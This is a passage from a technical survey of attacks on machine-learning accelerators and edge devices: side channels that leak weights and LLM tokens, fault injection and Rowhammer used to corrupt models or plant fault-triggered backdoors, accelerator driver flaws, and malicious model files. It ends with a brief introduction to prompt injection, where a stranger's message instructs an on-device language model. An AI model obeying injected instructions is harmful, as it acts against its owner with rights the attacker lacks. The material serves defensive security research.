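A generative network that reconstructs images from a side-channel signal can add convincing details that the signal never contained, because it has learned what pictures generally look like. A sharp reconstruction of a face is therefore weak evidence on its own that the signal revealed that face. A better test is whether the reconstruction identifies the right person among many similar ones. *ML-Assisted Power Side-Channel Attacks on ML Accelerators in Shared FPGAs* (2026) measures how much of each reconstruction comes from the side channel. In the paper's attack, a circuit on the same programmable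 chip senses the power use, so the attacker needs no probe.

Language models can leak their output too. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer, while it ran a version of Llama with about a billion weights. At each step, the model produces a list of 2,048 numbers and multiplies it by a large table to get a score for each of 128,256 possible tokens (words or parts of words). This multiplication takes about 22 milliseconds and leaves a clear signal.

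The researchers identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" or "HIV", the model was producing. They had recorded 2,415 traces for each word, keeping the prompt, the processor speed and the word's position fixed. Identifying words in ordinary conversation would be much harder.

They also estimated the 2,048 numbers from the signal and multiplied them by the public table to rank every possible token. For words missing from the training traces, the correct token was among the top 100 in 67% of cases. This narrows the choice considerably but doesn't recover the exact text. Because the 2,048 numbers also depend on the prompt, the researchers could reconstruct its general meaning.

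### Timing and shared caches

Some side-channel attacks don't require a probe. A processor keeps recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache, which several programs may share. When a language model processes a token, it looks up that token's row in a table. Another program on the device can clear the cache, wait, and measure how long each row takes to read. A fast read means the model has just used that row. Alhalawani and colleagues cite an attack of this kind that recovered up to 40% of English text. The attacker has to get a program onto the device, and the two programs have to share the memory that holds the table.

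*A Constant-Time Implementation Methodology for Activation Functions on Microcontrollers* (2026) shows that running time can also reveal activation functions, even after a maker has shifted the operations in time to hide them. Its remedy is to make the functions take the same number of steps for every input.

### Masking, shuffling and their costs

Masking hides a weight by splitting it into random parts. For each run, the chip picks a random number r and uses

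w·x = r·x + (w − r)·x

Masking splits a secret weight w into a random number r and the remainder w − r, and the chip multiplies the input x by each part separately. If w is 3 and r is 10, the chip calculates 10x and −7x. In the next run r might be −4, giving −4x and 7x. The sum is always 3x, but an attacker can no longer predict either part from a guess about w. The attacker has to combine measurements of both, which takes many more traces. ReLU is harder to mask because it depends on whether the sum is negative, which can't be determined from either part alone.

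Masking can come with a mathematical proof of security, but *Double Strike* (2026) notes that the computation it requires grows with the square of the number of parts each secret value is split into. Going from two parts to four would roughly quadruple the computation, which may take more energy than a battery-powered sensor can spare.

Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order. If a filter has nine weights, the one under attack is at any given position in only one run out of nine. The correlation therefore falls to about a ninth, and because the number of traces needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, the attacker needs about 81 times as many. If the attacker adds up all nine positions in each trace, they need only about nine times as many. On the Orin Nano, that extends collection from one day to nine, so shuffling mostly just delays a patient attacker who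 owns the device. The step that picks the random order can also leak information, and *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) proposes a version that resists side-channel analysis.

A defense that needs less computation is to skip some operations at random, which disturbs the attacker's calculations while the model still gives nearly the same answers. *Double Strike* presents an attack that breaks this type of defense.

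Masking and shuffling require control over the chip's basic operations, which makers who buy a finished accelerator don't have. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues therefore moved the protection into training. They train several versions of each layer, push the versions' weights apart, and make sure that any combination of versions still works. The device then picks a version of each layer at random for every run. The Edge TPU cannot do this directly, so for image filters it calculates all the versions in random order and multiplies the unwanted results by zero.

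| Model | Versions per layer | Inference time | File size | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 2 | 3.4 times | 2.3 times | +0.6 |
| Handwritten digits | 8 | 5.1 times | 4.3 times | −0.5 |
| Small photos | 2 | 2.6 times | 2.1 times | −0.5 |
| EfficientNet, first two layers only | 3 | 3.2 times | 1.04 times | −0.3 |

EfficientNet's time rose from 19.5 to 62 milliseconds, so a camera that had kept up with 30 pictures a second would manage only 16.

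The researchers measured the benefit with a standard test that compares traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs. A score above 4.5 counts as a detectable leak. With two versions and 100,000 traces, the score for the digit model's second layer fell from 312 to 101, while the first layer's score barely changed, from 155 to 152. Using eight versions that were much further apart brought most of the second layer below 4.5, but that test used only 20,000 traces. The score grows with the square root of the number of traces, so a score of 4.5 in that test would be about 10 with 100,000 traces, which an attacker who owns the device can easily collect.

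The test measures whether a leak is detectable, not how much work extraction would take, so the real gain in security is uncertain. An attacker also needs to recover only one version of each layer, because any combination of versions works. The method does not protect the user's data, and the researchers attribute the leak that remains in the first layer to the input itself.

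## Causing errors with electrical and electromagnetic faults

Someone who can hold a probe against a chip to measure its emissions can also inject faults, which means physically disturbing the chip so that it computes or stores something wrong. Researchers developed the technique in the 1990s to break encryption. On a chip that runs a model, an attacker can also target the weights, the values passing between layers and the instructions that process them.

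### How faults arise

A digital chip works in steps set by a clock. In each step, signals must pass through the circuits and settle before a register stores the result. Suppose a step lasts 10 nanoseconds and an addition takes 8. If a brief drop in the supply voltage slows the addition to 11 nanoseconds, the register may store a wrong value. A stray clock signal after 6 nanoseconds has the same effect. Overheating a chip also causes errors by disrupting this timing, according to *Fault Attacks on Secure Embedded Software* (2020).

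An electromagnetic pulse from a small coil induces currents inside the chip, so the attacker can disturb one area without electrical contact. A laser is more precise and can flip single bits, but the attacker usually has to open the chip's package first. Rowhammer needs no equipment, only a program that reads one row of memory cells so often that cells in neighbouring rows lose their charge and their bits flip. It affects DRAM, the main memory of phones and computers, but not the flash and static memory in which microcontrollers usually store a model's weights.

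Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimate the costs and success rates in *SoK: A Beginner-Friendly Introduction to Fault Injection Attacks*:

| Method | Area affected | Equipment | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage or clock disturbance | Often the whole chip | $50–600 | 1.4% |
| Electromagnetic pulse | Part of the chip | $4,000 to over $10,000 | About 2% |
| Laser | Down to single bits | $500 to over $50,000 | Nearly 100% |
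| Rowhammer | Cells next to the rows being read | None | Not given |

The success rates come from individual experiments and depend heavily on the chip and the goal.

A fault can change a stored bit or make the processor skip an instruction. Many classifiers turn their scores z into probabilities with the softmax formula

p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ e^(z_j)

and calculate the sum in a loop, one class at a time. Hommes, Dankbaar and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Stealthy Feature Map Backdoors via Physical Fault Injection*, describe an earlier experiment in which a clock fault ended this loop after the first class. The sum then contained only that class's term and the other outputs stayed at zero, so the first class got a probability of 1 whatever the picture showed. If the first class in a camera's model means "no person", one such fault hides whoever is there.

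### What one wrong bit does to a weight

In the 32-bit floating-point format, a number with an 8-bit exponent e and a 23-bit fraction m has the size

2^(e − 127) × 1.m

The damage from a bit flip depends almost entirely on which bit flips. When a weight of 0.5 is stored as a 32-bit floating-point number, its exponent field is 126, or 01111110 in binary, and its fraction is zero. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to the field, which makes it 254 and the weight 2^127, or about 1.7×10^38. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight by only 0.00000006.

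A bit flip that sets a weight's exponent to all ones turns the weight into infinity or "NaN" (not a number). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one NaN weight can corrupt the output of every later layer.

With 8-bit integers and a scale s of 0.01, a weight of 0.64 is stored as 64, or 01000000. The leading bit counts as −128, so flipping it gives −128 + 64 = −64, and the weight becomes −0.64. This change of 1.28 is the largest that a single flip can cause at this scale. The model's other weights may compensate for an error of this size, but not for the error of about 10^38 that a single flip can cause in a 32-bit floating-point weight.

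### One pulse at a memory chip

Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, measured this difference on four image classifiers, each in four number formats: 32-bit and 16-bit floating point, and 8-bit and 4-bit integers. They loaded a piece of a model's weights, up to 4 MB, into a memory chip, fired one electromagnetic pulse, and read the weights back. A separate computer then ran the damaged model on 4,096 pictures. They repeated this for 352 pieces.

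A single pulse changed 6% to 7.5% of all the bits in the chip, in much the same places each time. In the 32-bit models, about 1.3% of the affected weights became NaN, and others grew from around 1 to more than 10^38. Nearly all the floating-point models fell to about 0.1% accuracy, the same as guessing at random among 1,000 classes.

The most resistant model was the 8-bit version of VGG-11, which kept about 70% top-1 accuracy (the share of pictures for which its first choice is right). That figure holds only for damage to the middle of the network:

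| 8-bit model | Accuracy before | Damage near the start | In the middle | Near the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 68.8% | 0.07% | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.6% | 0.10% | 0.1% | 53.1% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.2% | 0.15% | 5.2% | 49.1% |
| VGG-11 | 68.2% | 0.15% | 68.1% | 54.1% |

One layer of VGG-11 takes up 98 MB in 8-bit form. A 4 MB piece is about 4% of that layer. The pulse corrupted about 15% of the bytes in the piece, so it changed only about 0.6% of the layer's weights. The first layers are small enough to fit in a single piece, and every later layer depends on them.

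Storing weights as integers therefore limits the harm from each wrong weight, but a model also needs many spare weights to survive a pulse like this. The memory chip could hold more than ten copies of the 325 KB person detector described earlier, which has no 98 MB layer to absorb the damage. The test used a bare memory chip without error correction, so its results are good for comparing number formats but not for predicting how often a finished product would fail.

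### Lasting damage in a commercial accelerator

The same team tested a complete product, a small accelerator that plugs into a USB port, in *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (Kučerák, Breier and Hou, 2026). At a sensitive spot on the chip, they made 256 attempts for each of three networks with one pulse during inference, and another 256 with the pulse one second before inference.

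In 18% to 31% of attempts, accuracy fell below 5% and stayed there until somebody reloaded the model. The device kept returning answers and reported no error. In another 12% to 40%, the device stopped responding and needed a restart, a failure that ordinary software can detect.

The collapses also happened when the device was idle with a model loaded. A device that checks the weights only while loading them would therefore miss this damage. An attacker does not need precise timing, but finding the right place is harder. When the researchers fired pulses at 2,750 random positions before inference, only three caused a collapse. They had found the sensitive spots in a search of about 16,000 attempts, on a single device with its casing removed.

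The attacker also had little control over the wrong answers. The researchers recorded the full output after 22 collapses. In 12 of them, the model gave the same answer for every picture, but that answer varied between collapses even though the pulse settings stayed the same.

### From simulated bit flips to physical ones

Many of the most dramatic results about bit flips come from simulations, in which researchers edit chosen bits in a file. Breier and colleagues list two from 2019. In one, flipping a single bit of a 32-bit model destroyed over 90% of its accuracy. In the other, flipping about 13 bits reduced the accuracy of models with integer weights to almost zero. This is consistent with the finding that integers are more robust, because an attacker who can pick the worst bits does far more damage per flip than a pulse that hits bits indiscriminately.

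*TBT* (2019) proposed using a few bit flips to plant a backdoor in a model that is already in use. DeepHammer followed in 2020 with a physical attack, using Rowhammer to damage models in a computer's memory (*Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, 2026). *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) presented the first backdoor planted with Rowhammer on real hardware, and criticised earlier proposals for assuming that Rowhammer can flip any bit.

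*ROBBIN* (2026) cites a measurement that only 0.05% of memory cells are vulnerable, so a given bit of a model has about a 1 in 2,000 chance of being stored in one. To improve the odds, the attacker first maps the vulnerable cells and then manipulates the system into loading the right part of the model there. *TFL* (2026), an attack on language models, began by finding 5.5 million flippable bits in its test machine. At the 0.05% rate, a 4 KB block of memory would contain about 16 vulnerable cells on average, so an attacker who wants one flip may cause several others and ruin the model instead of planting a backdoor.

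*GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) flipped bits in the memory of a workstation graphics card. It found only eight flips in the four memory banks tested, but some hit the top exponent bit of a 16-bit weight. Flipping that bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, for example, and it reduced the accuracy of five image classifiers by 56% to 80%. The attacker needs to run a program on the same card as the victim, which is realistic on shared servers. On an embedded device, the attack requires vulnerable DRAM and either a malicious app or a successful break-in.

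### A fault as the trigger of a backdoor

Hommes and colleagues found a way for an attacker to choose which wrong answer a neural network gives. The attack combines a tampered model with a fault, and neither causes the chosen error alone. They tested it on ordinary microcontrollers with ARM Cortex-M4 processors, running small 8-bit networks that recognise handwritten digits or objects in small photos.

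The attacker first tests faults on an identical chip to find one that produces the same wrong value every time. In one case, a pulse while the chip was computing the second layer changed a single internal value to 127, the maximum for a signed 8-bit integer. The attacker then trains or edits the model so that this value at this position makes it output a chosen class. Without the fault, the value stays low and the model works normally. The input never contains a trigger, unlike with most of the backdoors described earlier.

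The researchers report how often the fault produced the intended change:

| Where the fault strikes | Electromagnetic pulse | Voltage disturbance |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the digit image | 34% | 32% |
| First layer, digits | 20% | 99.9% |
| Second layer, digits | 18% | 100% |
| One multiplication instruction, digits | 13% | Not tested |
| Second layer, small photos | 6% | 100% |

Whenever the fault produced the right value, the model gave the attacker's answer. Failed attempts usually matter little if the attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 13% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.87¹⁰, or 75%, close to the 76% the researchers observed.

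Preparation is a bigger obstacle, because the attacker has to get the tampered model into the product before it ships, own a matching chip, and reach the victim's device at the right moment. The researchers also modified the program to emit a signal when the targeted operation began. A real attacker would have to work out that moment from the chip's power use or emissions, which the researchers consider feasible but did not demonstrate.

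Four backdoor detectors were less effective against triggers deeper in the network. In the digit model, all four caught a comparable backdoor triggered by a pixel, but only one caught the one triggered in the second layer. In the model for small photos, three caught the pixel version and none caught the second-layer version. HAMLOCK, described earlier, evades model scanners in a similar way but needs a malicious chip, whereas this attack works on a standard one. For most purposes, a conventional backdoor would still suit the attacker better, because holding a sign up to a camera is much easier than placing a probe on its processor.

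### Faults that reveal a decision tree

A fault can also help an attacker copy a model. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) attacks decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of comparisons such as "is x below 3?". An attacker can find the threshold in a comparison, here 3, by trying different values of x and halving the possible range with each query. For a range of 0 to 10 and a precision of 0.001, this takes about 14 queries.

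Ordinary queries don't reveal comparisons that don't affect the answer. Suppose one path through a decision tree tests whether x is below 9, then below 6, then below 3. Any x that passes the last test also passes the other two, so queries along this path reveal only the 3. BarkBeetle uses a fault to force the "below 3" comparison to be true. The attacker can then raise x until the answer changes at 6, and repeat the process to find the 9.

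In software tests that assumed every fault worked on the first attempt, the method using faults took 4,092 queries for a tree with 147 endpoints, compared with 11,460 for an earlier method without faults. For a diabetes tree with 11 endpoints, the difference was negligible, with 248 queries compared with 256.

BarkBeetle tests real voltage faults only on the small diabetes tree, using a Raspberry Pi RP2350 microcontroller. The attack needed 29 successful faults, which took 703 extra runs according to the detailed results, or about 1,900 according to the paper's introduction. Even the lower figure brings the total to 951 runs, nearly four times as many as the method without faults. The attack did reveal repeated comparisons that the older method misses, but the researchers had switched off the chip's glitch detection and assumed that the attacker already knows when each comparison takes place.

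### Who could use these attacks

Fault injection works on commercial products. Liu and colleagues list attacks on a smart meter, a Starlink terminal, the Nintendo Switch, car control units and cryptocurrency hardware wallets. None of these attacks targeted a machine learning model. A fault that bypasses a device's start-up checks may be more useful to an attacker than one that corrupts a model weight, because it could let them permanently install a different model.

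As with side channels, these attacks are easiest on a device the attacker owns. To mislead someone else's camera, an attacker has to reach the chip inside it without being noticed. An attacker who only wants to disable the camera can cut its power, so the main reason to use a fault instead is to make the camera fail silently. Such an attack is more plausible on unattended equipment, such as a roadside sensor or an industrial controller, than on a phone in its owner's pocket.

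### Detecting and correcting faults

Range checks require the least computation of any defense against faults that make floating-point weights extremely large. If a model's weights all lie between −1.04 and 0.76, the software can reject anything larger than 2, as well as any NaN, with one or two comparisons per weight. The check cannot catch an 8-bit weight that changes from 0.64 to −0.64, because both values are within the normal range.

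Checksums can catch such changes. RADAR, a method that Breier and colleagues describe, stores a 2-bit code for each group of weights and checks the groups while the model runs. For ResNet-18, it detects 96.1% of attacks, adds about 1% to the computation and takes up 5.6 KB. The device has to repeat the check after loading, since pulses can damage an idle model. Some hardware does not allow this. For example, Intel's software for the Neural Compute Stick cannot read the weights back from the device.

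Kučerák and colleagues suggest testing such a device regularly with pictures whose correct output is known. A camera that processes 30 pictures a second could insert one test picture every ten seconds, which would use about 0.3% of its capacity. A single test picture may miss the damage, because in one kind of collapse the damaged model still agreed with the intact one on about 23% of pictures. If the errors were independent, five test pictures would reduce the chance of missing it to 0.23⁵, or less than 0.1%. Reloading the model restored its accuracy every time.

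Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that allow the hardware to repair damage. A common type adds one byte to every 16, which takes up 6.25% of the memory. It corrects one wrong bit in each group and detects two, but three or more can go undetected. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) reports 387 double and two triple bit flips on four models of workstation graphics card. With error correction switched on, the attack still crashed one card about once an hour and could also give an ordinary program full control of the system. Electromagnetic pulses can do more damage. If a pulse changes 6% of bits, a group of 128 bits contains nearly eight errors on average, although the errors tend to cluster.

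These checks on stored weights do not detect a fault that changes only one calculation, such as the trigger used by Hommes and colleagues. To detect such a fault, the device has to repeat the calculation and compare the results, which at least doubles the work. Running the whole model twice on the same chip does not reveal incorrect weights, because both runs give the same wrong answer. Kučerák and colleagues therefore recommend two separate accelerators to detect errors, or three so that the majority result overrides a faulty one.

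Hommes and colleagues tested a more selective version that repeats individual operations using random numbers. To copy a value x, the device calculates (x + r) − r twice, with a different random r each time, and compares the results. In 500 attempts with electromagnetic pulses, this method detected a fault in 21.4%, and no faults went undetected. Protecting the multiplication instruction in the same way requires ten instructions instead of one, which would make the model roughly ten times slower.

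Two well-timed faults can still defeat this defense, for example if one corrupts a result and the other skips the comparison. If each fault works 13% of the time and they are independent, both work in 1.7% of attempts, so the attacker needs an average of about 59 attempts instead of about eight. The researchers' equipment could not fire a second strong pulse soon enough, but they say other commercial equipment can.

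## Accelerators and inference software as a way into the device

Some attackers want control of the device and have no interest in its model. A phone's operating system stops an ordinary app from reading another app's messages, but the accelerator and its driver often have much wider access to memory. A mistake in either, or in the software that loads models, can give the app that wider access.

Most of these attacks start with code that already runs on the device. On a phone, this can be any app the owner installs. On a camera, the attacker usually has to take over another program first, such as the one that answers requests from the network. That program may have few rights, and the attacker can use the accelerator to gain the rest, a step called privilege escalation.

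### How an app hands work to an accelerator

The kernel, the core of the operating system, controls which memory each program can use. It divides memory into pages, typically 4 KB each, and keeps a page table for every program. Whenever a program uses an address, the processor's memory-management unit looks it up in that program's table. If the table has no entry for the address, the access fails.

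An accelerator fetches inputs and weights from memory by itself (direct memory access), so the main processor's checks do not apply. Many chips have a second memory-management unit for such components, the IOMMU, which looks up the accelerator's addresses in a separate table. How well this protects memory depends on what the driver, the kernel software that controls the accelerator, puts in the table.

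Danduri, in slides on the study *Speed Kills*, describes the sequence for an image classifier that uses NXP's software:

1. The driver creates a page table for the accelerator and tells the accelerator where to find it.
2. The app asks the driver for a region of memory that the app, the kernel and the accelerator can all use.
3. The inference software inside the app writes a list of commands into that region, with the locations of the data.
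4. The driver adds the pages that hold the app's data to the accelerator's table and submits the commands.
5. The accelerator carries them out and writes the result to memory, where the app reads it.

The app writes the commands itself because going through the kernel more often would be slower, so the kernel may submit commands it has never examined.

The accelerator needs very little memory to classify a picture. In 8-bit form, the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture fit in 37 pages of 4 KB each, and the classifier's 1,001 output values fit in one more. The weights, commands and intermediate results also need some space. But according to Danduri, vendors map entire regions of memory in advance to save time, and a 4 GB region contains more than a million pages.

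### The confused deputy

Suppose a malicious app gives the accelerator the address of another app's data instead of the address of its own picture. The operating system would stop the app from reading that memory directly, but the accelerator can read it if the pages are in the accelerator's table. If the model just copies its input to its output, the app would receive the data. If the app instead gives a kernel address for the result, the accelerator may overwrite the kernel's data, which can give the app control of the whole device.

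Security researchers call a component in this position a confused deputy. It has broad access rights and runs work for programs with narrower ones, but has no information about what each program is allowed to do. The attack doesn't require a malicious circuit, because the accelerator is working as designed.

According to Danduri, all programs share one page table for the accelerator, and the accelerator does not record which program sent a command. One program can therefore reach another's data, even when the kernel's memory is kept out of the table. The attacker doesn't need to write the app, since Danduri reports that corrupting four bytes of memory in an existing app was enough for the demonstrated attack.

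*Speed Kills* (Danduri and Machiry, 2026) examined accelerators from Google, Nvidia, Hailo, Texas Instruments, NXP, AWS and Rockchip. The researchers built a tool that combines a language model, tests on running systems and code analysis to work out how each accelerator handles memory. They found confused deputy attacks feasible on six of the seven, and estimated that the problem affects more than 128 chip designs and more than 100 million devices. The vendors acknowledged the work, and the problem is listed as CVE-2025-66425 in the public catalogue of security flaws.

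The 100 million figure covers devices with affected chips, and an attacker still needs to run code on each one. What the attacker gains also varies by product. An industrial computer may run programs from several suppliers, and the attack removes the barrier between them. A doorbell may run everything as a single program with full rights, so an attacker who has taken over that program has little more to gain from the accelerator.

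As a remedy, Danduri and Machiry propose checking the accelerator's memory accesses on demand. In a simulator, this added about 15% to the running time. A model that takes 28 milliseconds per picture would then take about 32, just inside the limit for a camera that processes 30 pictures a second. The slowdown may differ on real hardware, and a vendor would probably have to build the check into its next chip or firmware (the software that runs on the accelerator's control processor).

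### Flaws in accelerator drivers

A restrictive page table does not protect against flaws in the driver, because the driver is part of the kernel. These flaws are usually memory-safety errors, in which the driver writes past the end of the memory it has reserved or keeps using memory after releasing it. Attackers can often use such errors to take control of the kernel.

For years, researchers have found flaws in the software for phones' neural processing units (NPUs). In GitHub's *Fall of the machines*, a researcher combined three flaws in Qualcomm's NPU driver, all fixed in 2021, to take full control of an Android phone from inside the sandbox that confines ordinary apps. TASZK Security Labs' *Da Vinci Hits a Nerve* describes earlier attacks by several teams on Samsung's NPU software, then examines Huawei's. At Black Hat Europe 2023, Zhang, Wu and colleagues presented flaws in the NPU software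 of Samsung, Apple and Qualcomm in *Attacking NPUs of Multiple Platforms*. Criminals or spies had already exploited one of the Samsung flaws.

More recent work suggests that such flaws are still easy to find. Jhong, Ramdhan and Pan report 13 flaws in *Dancing with Exynos Coprocessor* after one month of research on Samsung's Exynos chips, 10 of them in the NPU software. They chose the NPU partly because Samsung's access rules let ordinary apps open its driver. *Privilege Escalation via a Page Use-After-Free* describes Maar's attack on a Qualcomm accelerator driver on Linux 6.18. That accelerator is a cloud product, but the same mistake, a leftover page-table entry, could occur in any driver that maps memory. Vendors' bulletins still list similar problems, including one in the software that controls MediaTek's AI processor (MediaTek, 2026).

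| Driver | Mistake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung, CVE-2022-22265 | The driver frees the same memory twice | Real attacks |
| Qualcomm, CVE-2023-33114 | Two overlapping requests to unload a model free the same memory twice | Full control of a Galaxy S20 5G |
| Samsung, CVE-2025-23099 | Missing length check | An ordinary app can write to kernel memory |
| Qualcomm Cloud AI | A page-table entry remains after the kernel frees the page | Read and write access to physical memory |
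| MediaTek, CVE-2026-20467 | Missing bounds check | Possible privilege escalation |

STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-23099* describes a simple mistake of this kind. The driver reserved memory for a queue when an app first stated the queue's size. If the app later stated a larger size, the driver accepted it without reserving more memory. If the queue had room for two entries and the app then stated a size of ten, the driver would write eight entries into memory that belonged to something else. The flaw was present on the Galaxy S24+ and has a severity score of 7.8 out of 10. One reason the score isn't higher is that the attacker needs an app on the phone.

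Fixes can take months to reach users. STAR Labs reported this flaw on 8 December 2024, and Samsung released a patch on 2 June 2025. According to Jhong and colleagues, Samsung's phone division said its reward programme did not cover the flaws because a different Samsung company makes the Exynos chips. Makers of cameras and industrial controllers face a similar division of responsibility when they buy chips from another company. Qualcomm, for example, lists a high-severity flaw from 2026 in the service for its signal processor. It sends patches to device makers and tells users to ask those makers whether their device has been patched.

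STAR Labs' *Samsung Exynos NPU Driver Use-After-Free in IMB Memory Buffer* lists seven chips affected by a single driver flaw. In March 2026, Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Samsung products* recorded further flaws in the NPU driver that can crash a device. A crash is less serious for a phone, which can restart, than for a machine that has to keep running.

### When data change after the check

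Memory shared between an app and an accelerator makes one kind of mistake particularly likely. The kernel reads a value from the shared memory and confirms that it is within the permitted range, then the accelerator's firmware reads the value again and uses it. If the app changes the value between the two reads, the firmware uses a value that was never checked.

Suppose a table has 20 entries, numbered 0 to 19. The app first writes 5, which passes the check, and then replaces it with 500. The firmware then reads far past the end of the table, and the value it finds there determines where it reads or writes next.

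Zhang and colleagues found this mistake in Samsung's fix for its NPU firmware, which had accepted out-of-range numbers in compiled models. Samsung had added range checks to the kernel and the firmware, but one of the values stayed in shared memory, where an app could change it after the kernel's check. The researchers used this flaw, CVE-2023-42483, to run their own code on the NPU's control processor, and then found similar flaws.

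After the initial break-in, the firmware was easy to exploit because it lacked three protections that phones' main operating systems have had for many years. The phone did not check the firmware's signature before loading it, the firmware's memory layout was always the same, and the NPU could execute instructions stored in memory meant for data. A maker that asks a chip supplier about security should therefore ask about the accelerator's firmware as well as the driver.

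The fix for this kind of mistake is to copy the value into memory that the app cannot change, then check and use only that copy. Copying takes extra time, which the shared memory was meant to save.

### Model files as untrusted input

Before an engine such as LiteRT, ONNX Runtime or llama.cpp can run a model, its parser must read the model file's description of the weights and reserve memory for them. A malicious file can contain a description that does not match the data.

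For example, a file may describe a table of weights with 65,536 rows and 65,537 columns, one byte per weight. The table needs 4,295,032,832 bytes. If the parser calculates this size as a 32-bit number, whose maximum is 4,294,967,295, the result wraps around to 65,536. The parser then reserves 64 KB and may copy far more than that into it. Checking the final size won't catch the error because 65,536 is a plausible size, so the parser has to check for overflow during the multiplication.

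Zhang and colleagues describe an integer overflow of this general type in Apple's Neural Engine software, CVE-2022-32899, that caused writes outside the reserved memory. In a related flaw, CVE-2022-32948, the software used an index from a model's weight-file information without checking that it was in range. Zhang and colleagues found another flaw while studying Apple's fix for that one. The Samsung firmware flaws described above also arose while the NPU was reading a compiled model.

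The access an attacker gains from such a flaw depends on where the parser runs. If it runs inside an app, the attacker gains the app's rights. That is serious when the app opens models from strangers, but it gives nothing new to an attacker who wrote the app. If the parser is part of the driver or the accelerator's firmware, a malicious app can supply its own model and gain rights it never had. Makers of malicious apps therefore have more reason to target parsers for compiled models, even though ordinary engines process far more files.

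For a product with one built-in model, a malicious model file has to come through the supply chain or the update channel. An attacker who can replace the model can already change its answers, and a parser flaw could also give them control of the whole device. The risk is more immediate for apps that let users download language models from public sites and run them locally, because the file comes from someone neither the app's maker nor the user knows.

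### Formats that can carry code

Some model formats allow files to contain code by design, so an attacker does not need a flaw in the parser. The best-known example is pickle, a Python format that developers have long used to save PyTorch models. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding objects, and those instructions can call almost any function. Loading a malicious file can therefore run commands with the rights of the program that loads it.

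Few small devices run Python, and developers normally convert a pickle file to another format before the product ships, so the danger is greatest on the computer where a developer opens a downloaded model. From there, an attacker might change the finished product before the maker signs it.

Formats such as safetensors avoid this problem by storing only a description and the weights. They still need a careful parser, because the description can contain false sizes. Some formats, such as ONNX, can keep weights in separate files that the model refers to by name. An engine that accepts any name may open files outside the model's folder. Even a format without general-purpose code can contain commands for an accelerator, so security still depends on what the accelerator can reach.

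### Restricting access and testing the parts

The most direct defense against confused deputy attacks is a separate page table for each program, containing only the pages needed for the current job. The driver should remove the entries when the job ends, before the kernel gives the memory to another program. The table can still expose slightly more memory than the job needs, because it works in whole pages. The 37 pages for the picture hold 1,024 bytes more than the picture needs, so the driver should make sure that nothing else is stored in those bytes.

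Some existing hardware may not support separate tables. Danduri suggests that the driver could inspect every command before submitting it, but notes that vendors might have to open the closed software that builds the commands so that the driver can interpret them. Alternatively, the accelerator could get confirmation from the main processor before using each memory region.

Linux has a shared framework for accelerator drivers, which could spare vendors from solving these problems separately. *Demystifying Linux NPU Subsystem* (Linux Plumbers Conference, 2025) compares vendors' separate NPU software to the early days of graphics drivers. It reports that the shared framework works for image models but has gaps for language models, including a lack of execution contexts. A context keeps the state of each user's work separate, so it would be a natural place to record which memory that user may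 access.

A device can also restrict which software can access the driver. On a phone, apps could send their models to a system service, and only that service would have access to the NPU. The service becomes a target too, but it can reject malformed requests before they reach the kernel. Zhang and colleagues also call on vendors to tighten their access rules.

Sandboxed loading applies the same idea to model files. A separate process with almost no rights reads the file, so an attacker who takes over the process can't reach the user's data. This works well on the main processor. But a process that also uses the accelerator needs access to its driver, and GitHub's attack on Qualcomm's driver started inside a sandbox with that access. It is safer to use one process to read and check the file and another to submit the work to the accelerator.

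Fuzz testing looks for flaws by giving software huge numbers of unusual inputs, often made by changing bytes in valid files, and recording which ones cause a crash. Jhong and colleagues found one of the Samsung flaws by trying different values at random. Some start-up requests made the NPU's firmware stop responding and also crashed the main processor. Fuzzing is less likely to find mistakes that depend on precise timing, such as a value that changes between two readings. Firmware is also harder to test than an open-source engine because the tester needs the chip and may not see why it crashed.

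### Approving each job

All these defenses assume that the kernel has not been compromised. If an attacker has taken it over, an IOMMU offers little protection, because the operating system controls the IOMMU's settings. *WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) proposes using hardware that the operating system cannot change to check every job.

The test system used an accelerator that multiplies matrices. To start a job, software writes 12 values into the accelerator's registers, including the addresses of the input, weights and output, the sizes of the matrices and finally a start signal. The accelerator runs whatever the registers contain. A harmful job can consist entirely of permitted values, so checking each value separately is not enough. Suppose one approved job writes 100 results to a buffer that holds 100, and another writes 1,000 to a larger buffer. Combining the first job's output address with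 the second job's size would write 900 results past the end of the smaller buffer.

WADJET therefore approves the job as a whole. A separate, trusted board encrypts all 12 values together with a sequence number and adds a code that reveals any change. A circuit in front of the accelerator checks the complete package and accepts it only if the sequence number is higher than the last one, which prevents an attacker from reusing an old job. The circuit then writes the registers itself, so the software has no other way to start a job.

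In tests with a language model, the circuit released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of 14,700 altered or repeated ones. Each job took about ten microseconds longer to start. One pass through the model needs 210 jobs, so each pass takes about 2 milliseconds longer, a delay small enough for many uses.

The design works only if the legitimate jobs are known in advance. That is realistic for a camera that runs one model with a fixed memory layout, but much harder for a phone, where any app can bring its own model. El-Hadedy built the circuit in programmable logic, and a device maker who buys a finished chip cannot insert it between the processor and the accelerator. The circuit checks only the addresses of the data, so an attacker who controls the kernel can still replace the picture or the weights stored there. Its key and settings must also stay out of the attacker's reach, since resetting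 the logic erases its record of past jobs.

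## Hidden instructions to language models on devices

A language model that reads a phone owner's messages and can act for the owner is another confused deputy. In a prompt injection attack, a stranger sends the phone a message containing instructions, and the model may follow them using rights the stranger doesn't have. The attacker needs only a way to get text to the model, not a malicious app or a flaw in a driver.

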